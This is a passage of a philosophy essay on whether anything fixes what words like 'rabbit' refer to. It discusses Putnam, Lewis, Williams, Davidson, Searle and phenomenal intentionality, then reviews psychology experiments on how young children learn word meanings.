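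Putnam also argued that nothing in nature distinguishes causes from background conditions. We usually say that a match caused a fire, and not the oxygen in the room, but this reflects our interests. Devitt replies that if this argument ruled out a causal account of reference, it would also rule out causal explanations in psychology, economics and history. He admits that he has no theory of causation to offer.

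Lewis traces Putnam's mistake to the assumption that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If saying or thinking something were the only way to limit what our words refer to, whatever we said or thought would need interpreting too. So something other than our stipulations must limit reference. A Gricean could reply that the content of our thoughts settles what our words refer to. Lewis would have preferred to start with thoughts, but he expected the same problem to arise there.

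### Natural classes

Lewis doubted that causation was the missing constraint. He thought causes usually matter because speakers rely on causal descriptions, as when someone uses "beech" for whatever kind of tree causes other people to use the word. But a description is just more theory, and Putnam can reinterpret its words too. Lewis took his own proposal from G. H. Merrill, who had recommended it to realists but was not one himself.

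The proposal is that some things and classes are better candidates for reference than others, regardless of what anyone says about them. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, which form a more natural class than green things. Grue things, which are green until some chosen date and blue afterwards, form a less natural class than any of these.

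Lewis called the more natural candidates more eligible. On his view, the correct assignment for a language is the one that best combines making the speakers' theory true with giving their words eligible referents. A word can still refer to a less eligible candidate. For example, "grue" refers to grue things because philosophers defined it that way.

Eligibility can make it possible again for a theory to be false. No natural relation holds only between the plate and the spoon, so assigning that relation to the theory about ghosts gives a poor interpretation. Putnam could reinterpret the word "eligible" too, but that would not make that relation eligible, just as redefining "tonne" would not strengthen the beam.

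Lewis also suggested how to compare candidates. He thought the most natural properties were those that physicists try to discover, such as mass and charge. The longer it takes to define another property in terms of these, the less natural it is. A definition of cats would be very long, but the definition of a thoroughly arbitrary class would be far longer.

### Rabbits against complements and stages

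This comparison favours rabbits over their cosmic complements, though not because rabbits have sharper boundaries. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind him. Bruce is the more eligible referent, partly because the density and chemical composition of matter change abruptly where he ends. But a rabbit's complement begins exactly where the rabbit ends, so the two share the same sharp boundary.

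The complement's longer definition counts against it. To define it in physical terms, we would apparently have to define a rabbit and then add that we mean everything else. The difference is small, but it is enough to decide between two assignments that fit everything speakers say equally well.

Williams (2005) argues in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* that if the shortest definition of what a word ordinarily refers to has n symbols, the only definition we know how to give of what it refers to after a reassignment will usually have at least n + 1. He adds that there might be a shorter definition that nobody has found. In a universe that repeated itself exactly, for instance, we could exchange each rabbit for its duplicate without using a less natural class. Lewis's followers could probably accept some indeterminacy in such an unusual universe.

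In a footnote, Lewis wrote that Quine's rabbit stages, undetached rabbit parts and fusion of all rabbits "seem only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He thought a sensible realist wouldn't insist on perfect determinacy. So he came close to agreeing with Quine about the examples that started the dispute, but rejected the far wider indeterminacy that Putnam's argument implied.

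Comparing definitions doesn't help much here. We can define a rabbit stage as a brief segment of a rabbit, which makes the stage slightly less natural, or define a rabbit as a series of suitably related stages, which makes the rabbit less natural. Lewis believed that lasting objects are made up of their stages, so he had no reason to prefer the first definition.

His remark about boundaries favours rabbits more clearly. Large physical changes mark the beginning and end of a rabbit's life, but usually nothing marks where one stage ends and the next begins. Likewise, no sharp boundary separates the front half of a rabbit from the back half. If boundaries in time count as much as boundaries in space, Lewis may have conceded too much in his footnote.

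### When "dog" refers to a number

A preference for natural classes could also favour the wrong assignment. Suppose the spoon is standing in the cup. The theory about ghosts is then true if "ghost" refers to cups and "haunts" refers to containing, and both the class and the relation are fairly natural. Our whole theory of the world is much harder to satisfy, but Williams describes an assignment of numbers to our words that might do better than the ordinary one by Lewis's standard.

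He starts with a theory that contains only the sentences "There is a dog" and "There is something that is not a dog." Both are true if we are talking about the numbers 0 and 1 and "dog" is true only of 0. A larger theory needs more numbers. But if it could be true with only finitely many things, we can specify what every word is true of with a finite list, whose length depends on the theory and not on what dogs are made of.

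The definition of "dog" on the ordinary assignment depends on what dogs are made of. Suppose quarks consisted of smaller particles, and those particles of still smaller ones. Each new layer would lengthen the definition, because the definition has to start from the lowest layer. As an invented example, suppose the list for the numbers has 1,000,000 symbols, and the ordinary definitions have 600,000 if quarks are the lowest layer. If one more layer doubled the length of the ordinary definitions, they would have 1,200,000 symbols, and the assignment to numbers would be preferred because its list is shorter.

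A world could match ours from the quarks up, with people walking their dogs and calling them in for dinner, and yet "dog" would refer to a number there. For Lewis, this would be worse than indeterminacy, because the word would refer determinately to the wrong thing. We can't be sure that our own world isn't like this, since nobody knows how long the two specifications would be.

One solution is to treat some large-scale properties, perhaps including being a dog, as perfectly natural in themselves. Extra layers of particles would then make no difference. Williams thinks this would work but finds it embarrassing to add to our account of what the world fundamentally contains just to solve a problem about words. He also considers starting from Lewis's conventions, which connect sentences with beliefs, but leaves open whether a similar problem would arise there.

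Schwarz argues that Lewis never needed individual words to have natural referents. On his reading, Putnam's paradox concerns whether our whole theory could be false, and restricting what sentences can mean is enough to answer it. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, describes the more orthodox reading, on which a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. If Schwarz is right, Lewis avoids some of the trouble, but naturalness does little to answer Quine's question about the word "rabbit".

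### Why should reference favour natural classes?

Putnam called Lewis's talk of natural classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are the most natural, and that anyone who takes physics at face value should believe them. This is a reasonable defence of natural classes, but they could exist without our words tending to refer to them.

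Lewis thought the tendency of words to refer to natural divisions was part of what reference is, not a psychological discovery about what interests people. He argued that our words obviously have fairly determinate referents and that nothing else could explain this. Quine denied that words have determinate referents, so the argument gave him little reason to change his mind.

In his earlier paper, Williams connected Lewis's view of reference with Lewis's account of the laws of nature. For Lewis, a law is a regularity that belongs to the system that best combines simplicity with informativeness in describing the world. We judge a system's simplicity by how briefly we can state it in terms of natural properties. If a word's referent is whatever the best theory of the language assigns to it, naturalness matters to reference for the same reason. This makes Lewis's proposal less arbitrary, but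 the same measure of simplicity leads to the problem about numbers.

Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, gives a different explanation, which starts with perception and action, moves to beliefs and desires, and only then reaches words. On this view, the correct account of a person's beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she has perceived. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, says this favours natural properties because rational people form beliefs that would explain what they observe, and very unnatural properties don't explain anything.

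Suppose Sally sees one rabbit after another run from dogs and concludes that rabbits are afraid of dogs, which is a sensible explanation of what she saw. If we interpret her concepts as referring to complements, she has instead concluded that a peculiar relation holds between the universe minus a rabbit and the universe minus a dog. That is a poor explanation, so this interpretation makes her less rational and is therefore incorrect on Williams's view.

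Imogen Dickie objected that people can refer to things even in a world where the properties they rely on explain nothing. In her example, Sally notices that red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. In fact a demon with a tennis racquet is changing the balls' direction on a whim, so their redness explains no more than some unnatural substitute would. Yet Sally can still watch one of the balls and think about that particular ball.

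Williams replies that Sally has reasoned well from misleading evidence. Her conclusion is false, but it is still a good explanation of what she has seen, and it would not be if we replaced redness with an unnatural property. This reply requires that a property can be suitable for explanations even in a world where it explains nothing. Williams defends that claim by treating the demon's world as abnormal, which is plausible if we judge Sally's reasoning by how well it works in normal circumstances.

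Williams's explanation improves on Lewis's because it explains why naturalness should matter to the content of people's thoughts. But it works better against complements than against stages. A rabbit's fear of a dog explains why it runs, and one stage's fear of the dog explains about equally well why the next stage runs. Quine could also agree that we should interpret people as reasonable, and treat this as good advice for translators. Williams needs the stronger claim that an interpretation is correct because it makes the person most reasonable.

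## Whether intentions themselves have determinate content

Williams tries to explain what makes a person's thoughts concern rabbits before explaining what her words mean. Grice's followers need such an explanation too, because they rely on speakers' intentions to give "rabbit" a definite referent.

### Asking Quine's question about intentions

A Quinean can turn Devitt's complaint that the intentionalist account is incomplete into a regress:

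1. A speaker's word refers to rabbits because she intends her hearer to think of rabbits.
2. The intention can explain this only if it concerns rabbits and not their parts, stages or complements.
3. So something must make the intention concern rabbits.
4. If that is another of her intentions or thoughts, something must make it concern rabbits as well.

The regress doesn't prove that intentions lack determinate content. If a man borrowed his ladder from a neighbour, who had borrowed it from someone else, then however many borrowers there were, somebody must have owned it. Likewise, if words get their content from intentions, some mental state must get its content in another way. Intentionalists can say that something other than a thought, such as a cause, gives that state its content, or that some mental states are about particular things and nothing further makes this so.

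Quine ended his regress of background languages by taking his mother tongue at face value. Intentionalists can't do the same, because an intention would then be about rabbits only relative to a language, and they want intentions to settle what the words of a language refer to.

### Reassigning thoughts and words together

Proxy functions work as well on thoughts as on words, if thoughts consist of concepts roughly as sentences consist of words. Suppose Nora hears her dog Rex and tells her neighbour, "Rex is barking." She intends him to think of Rex, and he does. We can replace every object with its complement, in both people's thoughts and in their language.

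| | Ordinary assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's concept of Rex | the dog | everything except the dog |
| Nora's word "Rex" | the dog | everything except the dog |
| What Nora intends her neighbour to think of | the dog | everything except the dog |
| What her neighbour thinks of | the dog | everything except the dog |
| Their concept of barking | things that bark | the complements of things that bark |

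A great deal stays the same:

- Nora's belief is true on either assignment exactly when the dog is barking.
- If she infers that something is barking, the inference is still valid.
- The same noise causes her belief, and the belief leads her to make the same sounds.
- If she wants Rex to be quiet, the same events will satisfy her desire.
- Her word "Rex" still refers to whatever her concept of Rex refers to.
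- Her neighbour still thinks of what she intended him to think of.

The two assignments differ only in which objects Nora's thoughts and words are about. Intentionalists hold that her word refers to whatever she intends her neighbour to think of. This is true on both assignments, because her words match her thoughts on each, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs are made up of concepts. They identify what a person believes with the set of possible situations in which her belief would be true. There would then be no concepts to reassign, and the content of Nora's belief could be definite. But the dog is barking in exactly the situations in which its complement is the complement of something that barks, so on this view a belief that the dog is barking and the corresponding belief about its complement are the same belief. We could therefore know which belief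 Nora meant to convey without knowing whether "Rex" refers to the dog or to its complement.

### Davidson on discovering intentions

In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that a linguist can't discover people's intentions first and then use them to work out what their words mean, as intentionalists might hope. His subject was radical interpretation, in which an interpreter works out a speaker's meanings and beliefs together, without already knowing either. The evidence must be available to someone who doesn't understand the language, and Davidson held that it therefore can't include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions.

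An interpreter who doesn't know a word of a woman's language can still see that she wants a drink when she reaches for a jug. But to find out that she intends to warn her brother that barley will be cheaper after the harvest festival, he would normally have to understand what she says. An intention to make someone think of rabbits, and not of undetached rabbit parts, is at least as hard to observe.

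Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences that a speaker holds true, which he can identify before he knows what they mean. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near her. The interpreter supposes both that she believes it is raining and that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. He has to make these suppositions together, because people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. To get started, he relies on a principle of charity, assuming that the speaker is rational and that her beliefs are more or less like his own.

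The principle of charity still leaves an interpreter with choices. If a woman calls emeralds "blue", the interpreter can say that she means green and is right about their color, or that she means blue and is wrong. Davidson thought that either interpretation was acceptable if applied consistently, and that no fact made one correct rather than the other.

Davidson also accepted that reference is inscrutable. In his example, a theory takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. He compared the choice between such theories with the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and nobody asks which number is its real temperature. Unlike Quine, he concluded that there are facts about meaning, and that different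 theories describe them in different ways.

The comparison works best for the facts the theories share, such as when each sentence is true, and is less convincing for reference. The numbers 20 and 68 label the same temperature, but Rome and the area to its south are different places. Someone who intends to visit Rome seems to have one of them in mind, whichever theory her interpreter chooses. Davidson can reply that "visit" changes its reference along with "Rome", so the same journey would fulfil her intention on either theory.

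Davidson's argument about evidence does not show that intentionalists have the order of explanation wrong. A detective may discover a crime and its motive together, although the motive led to the crime. Similarly, an interpreter might have to discover intentions and meanings together even if intentions determine what words mean. To show that the intentionalists are wrong, Davidson needs the further premise that there is no more to meaning than interpreters could find out. A lecture handout, *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), traces his acceptance of inscrutability to this view of language as public, which gives speakers no special authority about what their own words mean.

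### Lewis on what determines beliefs and meanings

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and the workings of his brain, and want to know what he believes, desires and means. Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" rather than how anyone could discover what a speaker means.

Lewis assumed that two people alike in every physical respect couldn't differ in what they believe, desire or mean. Quine could agree, but Lewis counted many physical facts as relevant besides a speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour. Lewis proposed six principles that connect these facts with an interpretation of Karl, the speaker in his example, and he thought they were already part of our common-sense understanding of people.

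| Principle | What it requires of the interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would in his place. |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for moving as he does. |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes to speech fit a convention of truthfulness in his language. |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences. |
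| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes. |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours. |

Lewis spelled out rationalization with decision theory. Karl should do whatever has the highest expected value, which we calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by how likely he thinks it is and adding the results. Suppose Karl thinks rain is 70% likely, and getting wet would be worth −10 to him. Taking an umbrella is a nuisance worth −2, but it is sure to keep him dry. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.7 × −10 = −7, compared with −2 for taking it, so he should take it.

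But a man who thinks rain is only 10% likely and hates getting wet five times as much would also take the umbrella, because 0.1 × −50 = −5. Karl's behaviour fits both interpretations. Under the principle of charity, we would choose the first if the sky is black and we would think rain likely in his place. If Karl's evidence had misled him, we would attribute to him the mistake we would have made ourselves.

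Lewis would first use charity and rationalization to determine Karl's beliefs and desires, and then use truthfulness and generativity to determine what his sentences mean. This is close to Grice's order of explanation, and Lewis said he could have taken a principle similar to truthfulness from Grice. An intentionalist could therefore use Lewis's account to end the regress. Karl's intention would be about rabbits because the interpretation that best satisfies Lewis's principles gives it that content.

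But the principles don't clearly exclude complements. If we reassign all of Karl's concepts this way, every outcome keeps its probability and value, so the expected value is still −2 for taking the umbrella and −7 for leaving it. His beliefs are also true in the same circumstances. Charity might exclude complements if thinking about them would be a poor way to learn from evidence, but that requires something like the preference for natural properties that Lewis added later. Generativity favours simple rules, but Lewis was mainly concerned with the truth conditions of whole sentences, which all the assignments preserve.

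Lewis was willing to accept mild indeterminacy, for instance over whether "gavagai" is true of lasting rabbits or of their brief stages. He didn't believe in radical indeterminacy, in which interpretations that satisfied all six principles perfectly would assign Karl very different beliefs and desires. If someone found such interpretations, Lewis would conclude that his list was missing a principle.

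Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, held that if several interpretations of a speaker, Karl, tied for best, his attitudes and meanings would be indeterminate to the extent that the interpretations conflicted. We could then attribute to him either only what all the interpretations agree on or everything that any of them assigns to him. If they disagreed over whether he refers to rabbits or rabbit stages, the first policy would leave that open, while the second would have him refer to both.

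In the postscripts, Lewis also argued that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. A faulty calculator can have a number stored in a register even if the fault stops that number from having its usual effects, because the calculator is in the internal state that stores the number in others of the same model. Likewise, a state of Karl's brain might be a desire for fame because of what that state does in most people. Two creatures of different kinds could therefore have the same dispositions but different desires. Intentionalists wanted such differences, but these differences depend on how other members of each kind behave. A Quinean can reassign the thoughts of the whole kind at once, and the principles will again fit both assignments.

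### "I know that I mean rabbits"

Lewis was more confident that people have fairly definite beliefs than that he had found every principle. Anyone who shares his confidence might appeal to their own case. The American philosopher John Searle did so in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987). Searle accepted that Quine's conclusion followed from behaviourism about language. But he used the argument to refute behaviourism:

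1. If behaviourism about language is true, there is no fact about whether by "rabbit" I mean rabbit, rabbit stage or undetached rabbit part.
2. I know that I mean rabbit.
3. So behaviourism about language is false.

Searle objected to Davidson in the same way. He thought that if the view that language is public implies that reference is inscrutable, we should reject that view too.

Searle also argued that if Quine's thesis were true, nobody could understand it, because we couldn't tell "rabbit" from "rabbit stage". Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, replies that we need only recognise that these terms play different parts in a translation. This answers the objection, because English speakers say that rabbits live for years and that rabbit stages don't, so their behaviour distinguishes the two terms without settling what either refers to. McGinn, in *Difficulties with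 Indeterminacy*, notes that the possible meanings can be definite. The only indeterminacy may be in which of them a word expresses.

In another of Searle's examples, an English speaker says "There's a rabbit there". One French speaker translates this as a remark about *un stade de lapin*, a rabbit stage, and another as a remark about *une partie de lapin*, a rabbit part. Searle thinks both are simply wrong about what the English speaker meant. The lecture handout objects that we see the mistake only because we already know how to translate "stage" and "part". A Quinean can add that such translations would need changes elsewhere in the language, which neither translator has made.

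### Would Quine have to disagree?

Searle's main argument still depends on his knowledge that he means rabbit. Quine can accept the sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits", which is disquotational, meaning that it explains a word by using the same word without quotation marks. Like "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits", it is true on every assignment, because a proxy function reassigns "mean" too. "By 'rabbit' I don't mean undetached rabbit parts" also remains true. Searle could describe what he means in more detail, but any true sentence he used would also be true on the other assignments.

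*Pursuit of Truth* treats statements about reference as reports of how to translate, and *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) explains why this matters. Suppose Quine says that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, but that one could correctly take Smith's word "rabbit" to refer to cabbages. If these statements described each man's relation to animals or vegetables, there should be a relevant physical difference between the men. Quine doesn't need to find one, because he is only saying how one could match Smith's words with Quine's.

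Searle thought taking one's mother tongue at face value in this way was cheating. If behaviour is all there is to meaning, he argued, then a word's face value can't include any distinction that behaviour leaves out. Gregory replies that Quine never claimed face value included such distinctions. He thinks Searle finds by introspection only his own habit of taking English words at face value, which is the easiest way to keep a conversation going. A hunter whose companion asks him to spear a couple of rabbits doesn't ask whether to spear rabbit stages instead. He could reinterpret the whole of English, but that would be tedious and wouldn't help him hunt.

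Gregory explains how Searle could feel certain of what he means even if meaning were indeterminate. This doesn't show that meaning is indeterminate, because Gregory assumes that meaning consists in the effective use of language, which Searle denies.

The disquotational reply succeeds if Searle's only evidence is that he knows the sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" to be true. But Searle claimed to know what he has in mind. If he does have something definite in mind, reinterpreting the word "mean" won't change it, so the reply doesn't show that he is wrong.

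Searle's argument is much less persuasive because Quine agrees with the ordinary remark that Searle means rabbits, which is hard to doubt. Searle needs the stronger claim that something connects him with rabbits and excludes every other candidate, whatever translation anyone adopts. That claim is a philosophical explanation of the ordinary remark, and we can doubt it without doubting the remark.

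Even if Searle is right that he means something definite, introspection may not reveal what makes this so. In his postscripts, Lewis discusses Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes it is pretty. If Pierre had heard of Bristol under that name instead, his belief would have been about Bristol, even though he might have been psychologically identical. Someone who thinks causes fix reference can therefore agree that Pierre knows what he means by "Londres" but deny that anything he can introspect makes it the name of London.

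### Does conscious experience settle it?

Gregory complains that Searle never explains what makes meaning rabbit different from meaning rabbit stage. The American philosophers Terence Horgan and George Graham answered this question in "Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy" (2012). They held that thinking has a conscious character of its own, and that this character gives thoughts determinate content. Thinking that a rabbit is nearby would then be a different experience from thinking that an undetached rabbit part is nearby. This would end the regress, because a conscious thought would have its content without interpretation.

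Many people will find that these thoughts feel different, perhaps because they say different words to themselves, or picture a whole animal in one case and an ear in the other. But a difference in experience does not always indicate a difference in content. For example, a bilingual person's thought that there is a rabbit in the garden may feel different in French and in English, although its content is the same.

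Differences in content may also make no difference to experience. Suppose one woman thinks a rabbit is a brief stage with earlier and later counterparts, and another thinks it is wholly present throughout its life. They watch the same rabbit cross a lawn, and each thinks, "There's a rabbit." The rabbit presumably looks the same to both, and there is no obvious reason why the thought should feel different. Horgan and Graham could say that both women are thinking about the same thing and disagree only about its nature. That is plausible, but then their shared experience doesn't reveal whether the thing is a stage.

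A series of suitably related rabbit stages would look exactly the same as a single rabbit that lasts as it moves across the lawn.

Conscious experience seems more useful against interpretations that appeal to complements. The philosopher Adam Pautz, in "Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory" (2021), combined Lewis's approach with the view that sensory experience has content of its own. He would start with what a person's experiences present to her, then look for the beliefs and desires that make most sense of her given those experiences. Suppose a woman's experience presents something brown and rabbit-shaped a few feet away. The belief that a rabbit is there is a reasonable response, while a belief about the rabbit's complement, the rest of the universe, is harder to connect with what she sees.

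If experience has content of its own, a proxy function can't reassign it the way it reassigns words, and Lewis's principles have a fixed starting point. But rabbits and their present stages have the same colour, shape and position, so sensory experience alone doesn't distinguish them. Lewis's other principles would have to distinguish them, or some mild indeterminacy would remain.

Quine would still ask what makes the woman's experience present something rabbit-shaped a few feet away rather than its stand-in. One could answer that experiences simply have such contents, which treats content as a basic feature of consciousness. That answer ends the regress but assumes that some mental states have determinate content, which Quine disputes.

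### What each side must deny

Quine has to deny that anything in a person's mind, including conscious experience, is about rabbits rather than their stand-ins, independently of how someone translates her words. This includes his own thoughts when he writes about rabbits. He doesn't have to deny that people know what they mean, as long as they express this knowledge in words they take at face value. Davidson can accept that there are facts about meaning, but he has to deny that any fact makes "Rome" refer to Rome rather than to the area 100 miles south of it.

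Intentionalists must deny that two assignments of content are equally correct whenever they preserve a person's dispositions, the truth of her beliefs and the way she reasons. Lewis can also deny this, because he thinks further principles rule out the radical alternatives. An intentionalist who can't find such principles must also hold that nothing further is needed to give an intention its content.

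## How hearers and young children work out what a speaker means

Philosophers disagree about whether anything fixes what "rabbit" refers to, but people who learn the word soon agree about when to use it. In *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991) say that young children learn eight to ten new words a day. Like Quine's linguist, these children have no dictionary or interpreter, but they also have no first language to translate into.

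In *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, Molly Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who hears the word "kumquat" in a supermarket fruit aisle. The word might stand for a fruit, its colour, its peel or the act of weighing it. The child will probably guess that it names a kind of fruit she didn't already have a word for. Psychologists have tried to find out why children make guesses like this.

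### One name for each thing

In 1988 the psychologists Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, beside one they had no name for, such as tongs, and said, "Show me a dax." *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap* (Diesendruck and Markson, 2001) reports that the children chose the unfamiliar object about 80% of the time. Markman and Wachtel proposed that children assume each thing has only one name, so a child who already knows the word "cup" takes "dax" to mean the other object.

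Markman also held that children take a new word to name a whole object, not a part of it or what it is made of. On its own, this preference would make it hard to learn words like "handle". But a child who already knows what a thing is called can take a second word to name one of its parts or properties. If she knows the word "ball" and hears someone call a ball "turquoise", she may conclude that "turquoise" names a colour.

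Molly Lewis and her co-authors combined 146 results from 48 papers on children's preference for matching new names to new things. The average effect was 1.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.55), which is very large for psychology. The effect was larger in older children. In *The development of a word learning strategy*, Halberda (2003) found that 17-month-olds favoured the new object, 16-month-olds showed no preference, and 14-month-olds favoured the familiar object. Other researchers have reported a preference for the new object as early as 12 months, so it isn't settled when the preference begins.

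Experience with language seems to strengthen children's tendency to match a new word to an unfamiliar object. The 12 results for children learning two or more languages averaged only 0.57, and the confidence interval included zero. Molly Lewis and colleagues also tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet. Shown one familiar and one unfamiliar picture, the children gave the new word to the unfamiliar one 84% of the time. Those with larger vocabularies did better, and once the researchers took vocabulary into account, age made no reliable difference. In another experiment, the preference was stronger when children had more practice with the familiar object's name.

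These results are consistent with children being born with the preference and applying it better when they are sure what a cup is called. But children may also learn it by noticing that most things they hear about have one name.

Choosing the right object is easier than learning the word. Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found in 2008 that young children who had correctly picked out the new object often couldn't identify it five minutes later. A preference that helps a child follow a request may therefore only begin to explain how she comes to share a vocabulary with other people.

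### Objects and stuff

In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine describes an infant's first words, such as "Mama" and "Milk", as one-word observation sentences that the infant learns by conditioning. He thought that words for people, objects and liquids all work the same way at first, each marking another encounter with something familiar. The child learns to distinguish an apple from some apple only later, by mastering words like "a" and "another" and the plural ending. English marks this distinction with count nouns, as in "two cups", and mass nouns, as in "some water".

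Soja and colleagues separated two claims in this account. The first is that children who haven't learned this grammar don't distinguish solid objects from stuff such as sand or water. The second is that they may notice the difference but still have no idea of a table as one individual thing. Research on infants already counted against the first claim, because infants expect a solid object to stay in one piece and move as a connected whole.

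To test both claims, the researchers showed 24 two-year-olds an unfamiliar object, such as a copper plumbing fixture, and named it by saying, for example, "This is my blicket." They then showed each child a white plastic fixture of the same shape and several pieces of copper, and asked which was the blicket. In other trials, they named a pile of a substance such as hand cream or hair gel. The child chose between the same substance in a different arrangement and a different substance in the original arrangement.

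The children usually matched the objects by shape and the piles by material. However, the objects had more striking shapes than the piles, so the children might have gone by whatever stood out. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with simple objects, such as pyramids and half eggs, and piles in elaborate shapes. Twelve adults who compared drawings of the items agreed that the piles mostly had the more complex shapes.

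The results hardly changed. In a group of 24 two-year-olds, children chose the item that matched in shape and number on 89% of the object trials but only 32% of the substance trials. In a group of 24 children aged about two and a half, the figures were 91% and 16%. A preference for whole objects doesn't explain this, because 12 other two-year-olds who were just choosing something to play with picked the whole object only 65% of the time.

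Grammar made little difference. Half the children heard "a blicket" and "some stad" instead of "my blicket" and "my stad", but they did no better than the others. The researchers also recorded the children talking and scored their use of count and mass nouns. Among the two-year-olds, these scores were almost uncorrelated with performance in the experiments (0.06 in the first and 0.04 in the second). With about 22 children in each comparison, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But many of the children succeeded while barely using the grammar, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

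The evidence against Quine's other claim is weaker. Soja and her co-authors point out that children matched objects almost perfectly when the alternative was a set of broken pieces. In an earlier experiment by Soja, where the alternative was a single whole object of a different shape, children of about two and a half chose the matching shape only 73% of the time. The researchers infer that children know a blicket has to be a whole object, but are less sure which features make something another blicket.

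However, a child could make the same choices by looking for two features, the right shape and being in one piece. The other whole object lacks only the right shape, while the broken pieces lack both features, so a child should be more likely to choose the whole object. The researchers say that having our concept of a table includes distinguishing one table seen twice from two tables that look alike, but their experiments didn't test whether the children could do this.

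Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones had argued in 1988 that children extend names by shape, whatever kind of thing is named. The children who ignored the shapes of the piles are a clear problem for this view. But children between 17 and 33 months old don't consistently extend names for solid things by shape until they know many nouns. So they may learn some of what guides them from their early vocabulary, even if not from grammar.

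The children in Soja's experiments had all been hearing English for about two years. In *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning* (1997), Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner gave a similar task to children learning English and children learning Japanese, whose grammar doesn't separate count nouns from mass nouns. By the age of two, children in both groups treated names for complex objects differently from names for stuff. The groups differed more over simple solid shapes, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, where English speakers were more inclined to treat the name as belonging to the shape. Quine therefore seems to have been wrong that children must learn the grammar before they can distinguish objects from stuff, although the language they hear may affect where they draw the line.

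### Reading the speaker's intentions

The psychologists Paul Bloom and Michael Tomasello emphasise a different ability, working out what the speaker is trying to talk about. Dare Baldwin tested this by having an adult name one toy while an infant was looking at another. The infants checked what the adult was looking at and took the word to name that toy. If they had simply linked the new word with whatever they were looking at themselves, they would have given the name to the wrong toy.

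Tomasello and his colleagues had an adult say she was going to find an object with an unfamiliar name. She picked up some things, looked disappointed and put them back, and then found one that pleased her. Children thought the name referred to the last object, even though it wasn't the first thing they saw after hearing the word. They apparently used the adult's expression to tell when she had found what she wanted.

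Baldwin's results are hard to explain on a simple conditioning account of word learning, but Quine could accommodate them. The adult's face is part of what the infant sees, and Quine says that children learn their first sentences from other speakers on suitably shared occasions. If the child and the adult are looking at different things, the occasion isn't shared in the way he requires. He would then have to explain how an infant recognises this and works out what the adult is looking at.

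Reading intentions could also explain why children take a new word to name an object they have no word for. Suppose a dinner guest asks you to pass the "cruet", and you see a salt cellar and an object you can't name. You will probably pass the second object, because she would have said "salt" if she wanted the salt. To infer this, you only have to assume that she is trying to make herself understood, as Grice supposed speakers generally do. You don't have to believe that each thing has only one name.

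Markman holds that children bring the one-name assumption to word learning from the start. Grassmann (2009) contrasts this view with two principles proposed by the linguist Eve Clark, that different words differ in meaning and that speakers share conventions about which words to use. Clark's principles suggest that a child who hears "dax" reasons much as you did about the cruet.

To test whether this reasoning applies only to names, Diesendruck and Markson gave 32 three-year-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects, such as a popsicle holder and a dumpling press. For half the children, the experimenter called one object a "zev" and only admired the other. When she asked for the "jop", they chose the unnamed object 82% of the time. For the remaining children, she said of one object, "My sister gave this to me", then asked for "the one my dog likes to play with". They chose the other object 73% of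 the time.

A present from someone's sister can also be a dog's favourite toy, so a rule against giving a thing two names can't explain these choices. But the children might have followed a broader rule that allows only one piece of information about each thing. In a second study, 16 children heard a name for one object while a puppet was inside his house and couldn't hear. The puppet then came out and asked for something using a different name.

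If the children were considering what Percy knew, they should have guessed, but they chose the unnamed object 78% of the time. However, only 3 of the 16 said afterwards that Percy didn't know the names of the toys. Ten said he did, perhaps because they assumed anyone who speaks English knows what things are called.

The third study used personal facts about the experimenter, which a stranger would have no reason to know. When Percy hadn't heard the first fact, the children chose the other object on 3.0 of 6 trials, the number expected from guessing. When Percy clearly knew it, they chose the other object on 3.9. A rule that allows one fact per object doesn't predict this difference, because the children had heard the same information either way. But the difference was less than one trial in six, and each group had only 16 children.

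Other evidence suggests that reading intentions isn't the whole explanation. Autism can make social reasoning harder, yet Molly Lewis and colleagues found a strong preference for giving new names to new things when they combined results from children with autism, language delay, hearing impairment and other conditions. The preference was somewhat weaker than in other children of the same age. There were only 15 results for all these groups together, so the finding is weak evidence about autism in particular.

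Children sometimes accept a second name for an object. Kalashnikova, Mattock and Monaghan (2016), in *Flexible Use of Mutual Exclusivity*, found that children did not do this when they had only audio recordings of the speakers, and concluded that this flexibility depends on using information from the communicative situation. Children may well start out tending to apply new words to new things, and learn to set that tendency aside when a speaker's behaviour gives them a reason.

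### What the choices leave open

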